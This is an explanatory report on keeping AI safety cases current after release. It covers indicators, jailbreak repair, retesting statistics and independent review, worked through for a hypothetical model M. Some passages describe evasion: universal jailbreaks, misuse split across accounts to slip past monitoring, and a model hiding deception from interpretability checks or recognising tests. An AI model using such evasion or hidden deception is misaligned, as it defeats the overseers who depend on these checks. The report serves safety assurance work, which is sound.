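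Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases sat unused on shelves after they were written. The *Nimrod Review* recommended shorter documents, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft were safe. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to a December 2009 statement by Haddon-Cave. The new name did not last, and Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence has rejected risk cases as a method.

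### How engineers keep safety evidence up to date

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) is the largest survey of how engineers in other industries trace the effects of changes on safety evidence. It collected 97 valid responses from practitioners in 16 industries and 28 countries. The respondents had most often done this work entirely by hand, and the difficulty they reported most was a lack of adequate tools. They also had little guidance, since safety standards usually require the analysis without explaining how to do it, and some do not clearly state when to do it.

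The survey suggests that engineers do less of this work after a system enters service. Of the 84 people who answered questions about timing, 43 analysed changes to a new system during its development in most or all of their projects. Only 19 did so for changes made during maintenance, and 20 had never analysed such changes. Most respondents worked for companies that develop systems, so other people may have handled the maintenance. The respondents were volunteers, many from aerospace, who answered about a decade ago. Better evidence is hard to find. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, noted a lack of empirical studies and based their own on 14 interviews.

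Keeping a safety case current should be easier to automate for AI systems than for aircraft. Much of an AI developer's evidence comes from tests that a computer can rerun overnight, whereas an aircraft's safety case may refer to hundreds of separate documents.

### Dynamic safety cases

Safety engineers have traditionally wanted a safety case to stay the same. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise this view as saying that the argument was invalid to begin with if engineers have to change it once the system is in use. This view gives a company a reason to avoid updating its safety case, because each update looks like an admission of error.

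In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers link to live data and update throughout the system's use. Their paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, uses an example from aviation. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* lists four activities: identifying the uncertain parts of the argument, monitoring data about them, analysing what the data imply for each claim, and responding by changing the system or the argument.

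The 2015 approach could show which part of an argument might have failed, but not how much more dangerous the system had become. Its developers acknowledged this gap in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024).

Cârlan and colleagues brought the idea to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, also in 2024. They proposed a management system that partly automates revising a safety case, and demonstrated it on a template for arguing that an AI system is unable to hack. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the management system's two main components. Checkable Safety Arguments connect the safety case's claims to the current state of the AI system, and safety performance indicators connect those claims to live measurements.

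There is little practical experience with such systems. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies relevant to AI safety cases and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring and decisions after release. In robotics, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) says that practical applications "remain scarce".

### Safety performance indicators

Safety performance indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim in a safety case, with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as violated. But a claim can be false even if the threshold hasn't been crossed, because the measurement covers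 only some of the ways the claim could fail.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators track earlier signs of trouble, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the two, because leading indicators are useful only if they predict harm. If tests of M's safeguards predicted five successful attacks a month and investigators found 50, the company would need better tests.

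Responses to a violation range from reducing the cars' speed to grounding the fleet. A violated claim low in the tree is usually less urgent than one near the top, because other safeguards may still prevent harm.

Engineers also have to decide how much weight to give old data. In Denney and colleagues' approach, they start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and revise it as new results arrive. Suppose M's classifiers missed 100 of 10,000 dangerous requests before release, or 1%, but missed 40 of 1,000 this week, or 4%. The combined rate is about 1.3%, still within the 2% that claim B allows, although the classifiers have probably just become much worse. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes treating the claim as refuted as soon as a leading indicator crosses its threshold within a recent period, whatever the older data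 show. This gives engineers an earlier warning but also more false alarms.

### What software checks and what people decide

For M, a management system like the one Cârlan and colleagues proposed might work as follows:

1. Engineers attach a measurement and threshold to each claim, and record which versions of M and its classifiers the evidence covers.
2. Software collects new measurements and labels each with the version that produced it.
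3. The software checks whether a measurement has crossed its threshold and whether the safety case still describes the system in use. If the red team attacked classifier release 12 and the company has moved to release 13, the software flags that evidence as out of date, even if every measurement looks good.
4. When a check fails, the software marks the claim and everything that depends on it as unsupported, and alerts the person responsible.
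5. People investigate the cause, decide whether the claim is really false, and choose a response. If they change the argument, someone with authority approves the new version.

Engineers have to choose which parts of the argument to automate. A computer can count blocked requests, but it can't easily judge whether the red team resembles real attackers or whether M's five claims cover every important route to harm. People also have to watch for changes that no measurement detects. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, mentions new laws, standards and best practices as reasons to update an argument.

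*ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, allows the checking software to report whether the safety case is still valid, but not to control the system itself. The system can use the result to return to a safe state. M's developer might similarly let an alarm switch on stricter classifiers prepared in advance. Letting an alarm end all access to M would be riskier, because a faulty test could cut off every customer.

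### Recomputing the risk of misuse

An indicator can show that a safeguard has weakened without showing how much more harm to expect. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate that increase and to repeat the estimate after release. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm. They assume the danger comes from novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

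Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as replacing a banned account. The result is an estimate of how much extra work the safeguards create for an attacker.

An "uplift model" converts this extra work into risk. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected yearly damage is

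*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. With safeguards, a novice needs more time to reach the same chance of success, and fewer novices persist that long. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* without any assistant, so it measures marginal risk.

Suppose 100 novices a year try to cause harm, and 20 weeks of work with an unprotected assistant gives each a 10% chance of success. If 40 of them would work that long, about four succeed each year. Safeguards that add 30 weeks leave only five willing to continue, and expected successes fall to 0.5. Then a new jailbreak reduces the extra time to five weeks, so 30 are willing to continue and expected successes rise to three. If each success causes $10 million in damage and nobody could succeed without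 the assistant, the expected damage rises from $5 million a year to $30 million.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. In the example above, if the limit were $20 million, the developer would have acted too late unless it had learned of the jailbreak before many novices could use it.

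Clymer and colleagues tested the one-month period by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices still had a lot of work to do. The developer would therefore have about two months to discover the jailbreak and one to respond.

That result depends on invented parameters and on attacks being slow. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak does not encourage more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and leave open the problem of attacks that take only a few days. A skilled attacker might use M to exploit a software flaw within hours, so a month would be far too long for M's developer. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to state how long an attack takes and set the response time accordingly.

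### Checking each new version

Updates to a model or its safeguards can make earlier measurements obsolete. Lee and colleagues suggest a reusable argument for this situation, the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and the developer supports it with four kinds of evidence:

- records showing that it followed a formal procedure for changing the system
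- tests that find no statistically significant decline in safety from the previous version
- safety performance indicators that stay within limits set in advance
- an audit trail showing who checked and approved the revised case.

The test for a decline can miss a large one. Suppose the old classifiers missed two of 100 dangerous requests and the new ones miss six. The difference could easily be chance, so the update would pass, although the true miss rate may have tripled. Lee and colleagues use a stricter test in another of their patterns, which requires the developer to show with a stated level of confidence that any decline is smaller than a set limit. The developer should also compare each version with the one its leadership originally approved, so that small declines don't accumulate unnoticed.

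Lee and colleagues' case study of an AI system for evaluating government tenders uses a different pattern, so it is not evidence that this one works. A company that builds a product on M would also struggle to apply this pattern, because M's developer might update the model without notice.

### An indicator table for Model M

M went on sale on 3 March. The numbers in this table are illustrative, but M's developer would need to fill in every column.

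| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Owner | Evidence expires | Action due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Testing measured M's abilities correctly | Success rate on 200 unpublished hacking tasks, each month, with the best tools available | More than 5 percentage points above the rate at approval | Head of capability testing | 3 June | Turn off long autonomous tasks; repeat the full tests within 14 days |
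| B. Classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests | Share of 2,000 dangerous test requests stopped each day, including newly reported jailbreaks | Below 98% | Head of the red team | 3 May | Switch to stricter classifiers the same day; test the monitoring against whatever got through |
| C. Monitoring catches what gets through | Share of 100 imitation attacks a week that monitoring catches in time | Below 85% | Head of misuse investigations | 3 June | Restrict new accounts within a day; find the cause within three days |
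| D. The company fixes new jailbreaks within days | Longest time from first report to tested repair in the past 90 days | More than 5 days | Incident manager | 3 September | Restrict the affected uses until the repair is ready; review the repair process within a week |
| E. M does not itself attack systems | Attacks on outsiders in 300 simulated runs a month, and the share of runs in which M recognises the test | One attack, or recognition in more than 10% of runs | Head of alignment testing | 3 June | Cut internet access for autonomous tasks; investigate and rebuild the tests within 14 days |

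The expiry dates cover periods when nothing seems to happen. If the owner has not renewed a claim's evidence by its expiry date, the claim loses its support, just as if the measurement had crossed its threshold. Claim B expires first because attackers improve quickly. To renew it, the company needs a new attempt by strong red-teamers, because the daily tests contain only techniques the company already knows. The owner of B works outside the team that builds the classifiers, and so has less reason to excuse a bad result.

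The developer could also list these thresholds in its Model Report, as the conditions that Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires.

### When M's monitoring indicator crosses its threshold

In the week of 13 April, M's monitoring catches only 60 of the 100 imitation attacks. The classifiers still stop 99% of dangerous requests, and nobody has reported any harm. The software marks claim C and the top claim as unsupported and alerts the head of misuse investigations.

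If monitoring still caught 90% of attacks on average, its weekly score would fall below 85% in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. A score of 60% would almost never happen by chance. With ten imitation attacks a week instead of 100, the same 85% threshold would produce a false alarm in about one week in four.

The investigators find that staff had introduced a new kind of imitation attack that week, in which one person splits a job among several accounts. Monitoring caught four of the 40 attacks of this kind and 56 of the 60 attacks of older kinds, so it has probably not deteriorated. The pre-release trial never included the new method, which weakens the evidence the leadership relied on to approve claim C.

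How much this matters depends on how often real attackers split their work. If they do it as often as the staff did, about four of the ten dangerous requests that pass the classifiers each day would succeed instead of one, or 20 over five days instead of five. If a universal jailbreak like the one in the earlier example appeared now, the total would be about 220 instead of 55.

The company restricts new accounts, which makes splitting harder, and searches its logs for groups of accounts that behave like a single user. It probably doesn't need to suspend M while it does this. If the search finds that attackers have been using the method for weeks, a broader restriction may be necessary. The software can't make that decision, because nobody anticipated the question when setting the threshold.

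### What indicators miss

Ratiu and colleagues raise several objections to their own approach. Any set of indicators may be inadequate for a complex system in a changing environment, a large safety case has too many claims to measure, and a response may come too late to prevent harm. They propose "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators themselves work. One records a serious loss that no lower-level indicator had predicted. Others detect when a violation recurs before staff have finished analysing the previous one, or when violations continue after a supposed fix.

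This helps, but Ratiu and colleagues describe the set as only a starting point and have not yet validated it. An indicator that responds only after a serious loss is also little use if the first loss could be a catastrophe. M's developer could learn sooner by checking whether its daily tests would have found each jailbreak that outsiders report. If the tests would have missed most of them, the indicator for claim B is poor, even if it has never crossed its threshold.

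Repeating a flawed test also does not reveal the flaw. If the test software cuts M off after two minutes, the monthly measurement for claim A will repeat the mistake and look reassuringly stable. The developer would need a different team to redo some of the work with different software from time to time.

### Routine approval and daily changes

Automation can also make people careless. If 100 indicators each gave a false alarm in 4% of weeks, staff would have to investigate about four false alarms a week. They might start dismissing alarms by reflex, as the train drivers did in Kelly and McDermid's example. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

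A developer can reduce the risk that staff dismiss alarms as a matter of routine by using fewer indicators with larger samples, and by requiring a written cause before anyone closes an alarm. Someone outside the team could then recheck a few closed alarms each month. Avoiding automation would not solve the problem, since the people who signed off the Nimrod's safety case treated it as a routine exercise without using any automation.

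A safety case that changes every day is also hard to audit. An outside reviewer might not be able to tell which version leadership approved, or whether someone quietly lowered a threshold just before M would have crossed it. The developer can let measurements update automatically but require the original approver's consent for any change to a claim, threshold or expiry date. UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the version of the product that produced it, and Lee and colleagues propose a registry that preserves each validated version of a safety case. A reviewer could then examine one fixed version and a dated list of later changes and alarms, instead of reading every daily update.

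## What must be shown before the case is approved again?

Suppose a universal jailbreak has defeated claim B in M's safety case, the claim that the classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests. The developer restricts M, trains a new classifier (release 13), and confirms that the reported prompt no longer works. This fixes the flaw but does not restore the argument for claim B, because that argument relied on a red team that now looks too weak.

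A developer can also restore an argument without changing the product. The reactor engineers in Kelly and McDermid's example only had to correct their analysis software and run it again.

### What a renewed case has to show

For M, the developer would have to show five things:

- It understands the cause. It can explain why release 12 let the requests through, and has used the explanation to predict which other prompts would have worked. If the predictions are right, the explanation is probably more than a guess.
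- The repair covers variants. People who did not build release 13 have altered the jailbreak in ways the developer did not train against, and release 13 still blocks it.
- The repair breaks nothing else. Release 13 still catches what release 12 caught, and programmers can still do their work.
- Someone has rechecked the other claims that rest on the same evidence. If the company built its monitoring from the same model as the classifiers, claim C needs new tests too. During the grounding of the 737 MAX, engineers found two faults unrelated to the one that had caused the crashes.
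- The developer has dealt with the reason the first review missed the problem. If the red team used outdated methods, a stronger team has tried again. If it ran out of time, the new team has had longer.

A developer under commercial pressure is most likely to skip the last two, because neither changes the product.

Loosening a safeguard calls for similar checks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August change that reduced false alarms. In the company's tests, the safeguards switched users with biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. This helps users, but the percentage does not show whether dangerous requests also get through more often. M's developer will want to relax release 13 when programmers complain, so the new approval should specify which later changes require another test.

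### How many tests are enough

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,740 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. These figures assume that the system fails each trial independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If there are no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

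Claim B allows the classifiers to miss 2% of dangerous requests, so about 150 trials without a miss would be enough to support it. M's developer already runs 2,000 trials a day. But showing a miss rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million trials. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

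The calculation also assumes that the developer counts every attempt at the test. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer can repeat the test 14 times, the chance of passing at least once is 51%. A company that patches a classifier, tests it, patches it again and reports only the last test could therefore pass by luck, even if none of the patches helped.

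Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how long to retest a nuclear reactor's shutdown computer after it fails a test and engineers remove the fault. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the computer would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test, with no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor.

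Their first rule starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *r* failures in *n* demands, the probability of a rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *r*), and testing continues until there is a 99% probability that *p* is below 1 in 1,000. With one failure, the total is 6,635 demands, whenever the failure happens. If it happens on the first demand, 6,634 more are needed, compared with 5,635 if it happens on the 1,000th and 2,033 if it happens on the 4,602nd.

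Littlewood and Wright preferred a second rule, under which a failure always makes the next test longer. The operator must show that the system will probably handle a given number of future demands without failing, for instance with a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46. The expected failure rate after *r* failures in *n* demands is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a first failure roughly doubles it, and the operator needs about twice as many demands to bring it back down. Even if the failure comes on the 4,602nd demand, the next test is 4,627 demands long.

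| Failures in total | Demands for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | First rule (99% confidence) | Second rule (next 46 demands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

Neither rule gives the developer credit for the repair. This is cautious but reasonable, since the fault engineers removed may have caused only a tiny share of all possible failures. Less cautiously, both rules assume that the repair has not made the system worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that a bad repair could do unlimited damage and left the problem unsolved. This problem matters more for AI, because retraining a classifier can change its response to any request.

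### How much of the old evidence still counts

M's developer has months of data on release 12 and wants to use it to support release 13. Other industries allow similar arguments. For example, French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. The EU's Code of Practice also has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

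Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what such an argument can support. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, whose failure rate is *a*. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − *c*(1 − *a*).

If *a* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 90%, this is about 10%. The assessor has a 10% doubt about the new system and hasn't said how often it would fail if that doubt were justified, so the calculation assumes that it would fail every time.

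Testing soon rules out such extremes. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and, as before, 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Ten tests without a failure reduce the worst-case expected rate to about 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.1%. Further tests can't bring this expected rate below 0.1%, because the assessor claimed only that the old system's rate was below 1 in 1,000.

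To support a lower failure rate, the assessor needs more detailed knowledge of the old system. In one example where the assessor has this knowledge, 100,000 tests without a failure support a rate of about 1 in 8,800 if *c* is 90%, and about 1 in 38,000 if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. An ordinary 99% confidence calculation that ignores the old system would need only about 40,000 tests for the first claim, but 175,000 for the second. The old system's record therefore reduces the number of tests needed only if there is very little doubt that the new system is no worse.

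Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as the starting estimate for the new one and then updating it with new tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. This is too optimistic because the new system may be mediocre in cases where the old one would have been terrible, and a mediocre system is much more likely to pass the tests than a terrible one. In the example with 100,000 tests, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 112,000, a third of the cautious figure.

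For a bug fix, they suggest that *c* is probably above 50%, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. They did not study classifiers, and nobody seems to have measured how often a retrained classifier is worse overall than its predecessor. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to more kinds of claims, but an assessor still has to justify the confidence they put into it.

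The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that people believe is no more demanding. Engineers believed this when they reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance system in Ariane 5, and they were wrong. M faces a harsher environment after its jailbreak becomes public, because attackers now know one method that worked, so release 13 could fail more often than release 12 even if it is better.

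### Why attackers break the independence assumption

The reactor calculation depends on two conditions. The demands on the computer were far apart, so one was unlikely to affect the next, and a simulator could produce demands representative of real ones. Neither condition holds for attacks on M, because attackers learn from each refusal, share what works and look for the requests that the classifiers handle worst.

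Suppose one in 10,000 possible wordings of a dangerous request gets past release 13. If testers choose 3,000 wordings at random, they have a 74% chance of finding no failure. But an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it every time, so for that attacker the failure rate is close to 100%.

Large test sets can also provide less evidence than they seem to. If the testers' 3,000 prompts are variations on ten techniques, prompts that use the same technique may give much the same result. With ten independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of techniques that work is about 26%, not 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how to calculate cautious bounds that allow for doubt about independence. These bounds help if tests resemble one another by accident, but they do not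 make past techniques representative of those attackers will invent.

M's developer should therefore also measure how much effort it takes to break release 13. The renewed claim B might be that a skilled team needs at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak. A reviewer could hire such a team to test this, and then ask whether monitoring and repair would be quick enough if an attacker succeeded.

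### What the 99% figure for Fable 5 means

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 tries would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100), and someone who made 300 would have about a 95% chance.

The tries may not be independent, however. Perhaps 1% of tasks always get through and the others never do. Someone with a particular task would then have a 1% chance of success, however often they repeated the request. But an attacker who adapts the wording after every refusal might do better than 1% per try. Anthropic published the percentage without the number of attempts. Five successful attempts in 1,000, for example, would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate just over 1%.

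Attackers also risk losing their accounts. If each blocked try has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who keeps going until a success or a ban has about a 17% chance of succeeding, but one with five accounts has a 60% chance. Anthropic could ban people more readily, but its new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so a single blocked request is weak evidence of bad intent.

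The low value of the outputs matters more. If weaker models can produce the same outputs, as Anthropic found, even a 63% chance of success adds almost no risk. The same leak rate would be far more serious for a jailbreak that produced working attacks on unpatched software.

The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported flaw, but it does not measure how well the safeguards resist other techniques. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* (Tom's Hardware) points out that the filter leaves the model's abilities unchanged and does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. Anthropic relies on several layers of defence against those techniques, and on finding major jailbreaks before attackers do.

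### Whether safeguards withstand new attacks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a safeguard's performance against known attacks is a poor predictor of its performance against new ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that the classifier LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of prompts using three kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Frontier developers probably use stronger classifiers, but they face the same problem whenever an attacker uses a new kind of attack.

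Defences based on a model's internal activity have also failed against attackers who adapt to them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work by Schwinn and Geisler on one such defence, Circuit Breakers. They made three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation and succeeded 100% of the time against both released models. The paper concludes that tests with fixed attacks systematically overestimate robustness, so M's developer should let its testers study release 13 and adapt their attacks to it.

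Safeguards have improved. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a similar, roughly 40-fold increase between model generations. But AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Protection also varied by subject. Davies reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a developer that has repaired its safeguards in one area can't assume that they are equally strong in another.

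A model may also have too many jailbreaks for its developer to fix one at a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that research by one of them had combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests for FAR.AI's leaderboard, but they report that a universal jailbreak has since got it to help with cyberattacks. If M had 200 universal jailbreaks and the developer blocked ten a month, blocking them all would take 20 months. Claim B would remain false for most of that time unless each fix also blocked many related techniques.

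### Repairing a flawed evaluation

If M's hacking tests stopped after two minutes, the developer has to fix them before it can learn anything about M. Before retesting M, it should check that the corrected software can record a success, for example by running a task that a person or another model is known to complete in an hour. Otherwise a second fault could produce the same reassuring result.

The developer then reruns the tasks that M failed to solve within two minutes. Those it solved still count as solved. The developer should keep the threshold it set before discovering the flaw, because it will be tempted to raise the threshold once it sees higher scores. If M does no better with more time, claim A is supported again without any change to the model. If M does much better, the safeguards may have to stop attacks they were not designed for, and the developer must also review claims B,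 C and D.

Every model in use that took the same faulty test also needs a new one. The developer should begin with the most capable models and those whose safety cases rest on inability alone. A model with strong safeguards can wait a little longer, because its case depends less on the test. The developer should also recheck any model it approved by comparison with M. Models no longer in use may need a new test if they serve as a baseline, since the flaw could have affected the results of both models being compared.

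If M has trained on the test questions, running the same test properly won't fix the contamination, so the developer has to write new questions and keep them private.

### When a sign of misalignment disappears

Suppose interpretability researchers find a pattern in M's internal activity that appears when M is about to deceive its users. If the developer retrains M by rewarding it for not showing the pattern, M may learn to deceive without showing it. The deception would then continue, and the developer could no longer use the pattern to detect it.

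Suppose each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing the tendency to deceive along with its sign, a 20% chance of removing only the sign, and a 50% chance of changing neither. The developer stops when the sign disappears. There is then a 60% chance (30/50) that the tendency is gone too, however many rounds it took, because the ratio of real to false repairs is the same in every round.

Passing a second test that played no part in the retraining can improve these odds. If the test detects a remaining tendency 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm, a pass raises the probability that the repair is real to about 88%. But if M fails and the developer retrains it to pass the second test too, that test becomes as unreliable as the first.

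The developer should therefore try to find out what in the training produced the behaviour, and change that. It should keep a copy of the old M for comparison and withhold several tests from the training team. It could also repeat the experiment that suppressed M's recognition of tests, in case the new M behaves better only because it recognises them more often.

Retraining also produces a new version of M. Its hacking ability, refusals and response to jailbreaks may all have changed, so much of the evidence for the other claims must be checked again. Adding a new classifier usually doesn't change M, so a jailbreak is easier to address than a sign of misalignment.

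### Who should judge the renewed case

The people who approved M's first safety case know which assumptions they accepted and why, but they also have a reason to conclude that the mistake was small and the repair is enough. Barrett and colleagues consider blind spots inevitable when developers assess their own systems, and recommend outside challengers explicitly tasked with finding flaws in the argument. They also tried replacing a panel of experts with language models to estimate confidence, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. However, a developer that used its own models would not get an independent opinion.

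The original approvers should explain their decision to the new reviewer, but they should not decide whether the repaired argument holds. Someone who took no part in the first approval could do that, with help from outside testers. The company's leadership might still decide whether to release M, since it is accountable for the consequences, but it should record its reasons if it releases M against the reviewer's advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar rule for disputes about the severity of jailbreaks, under which an independent expert can hear appeals, leadership must sign off any decision to overrule the expert, and the company publishes how often this happens.

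No fully independent party approved the return of Fable 5, since Anthropic, the government and Amazon had all worked on the repair. They had disagreed sharply in June, so their later agreement is some evidence that the return was justified. Anthropic has since promised to share with the government the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that others can test them.

Reviewers should set the conditions before they see any results. For release 13, they would decide who attacks it and for how long, what counts as a miss and how many misses are acceptable. They should also count failures across all attempts, as Littlewood and Wright did, so that the developer can't reset the count after each patch.

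The new approval can cover less than the old one. M could return first for ordinary questions, while long autonomous tasks stay disabled until a stronger red team has finished testing. If the team finds nothing serious by an agreed date, the reviewers can consider extending the approval to those tasks. If the team quickly breaks release 13, most users will still have a working model while the developer tries again.
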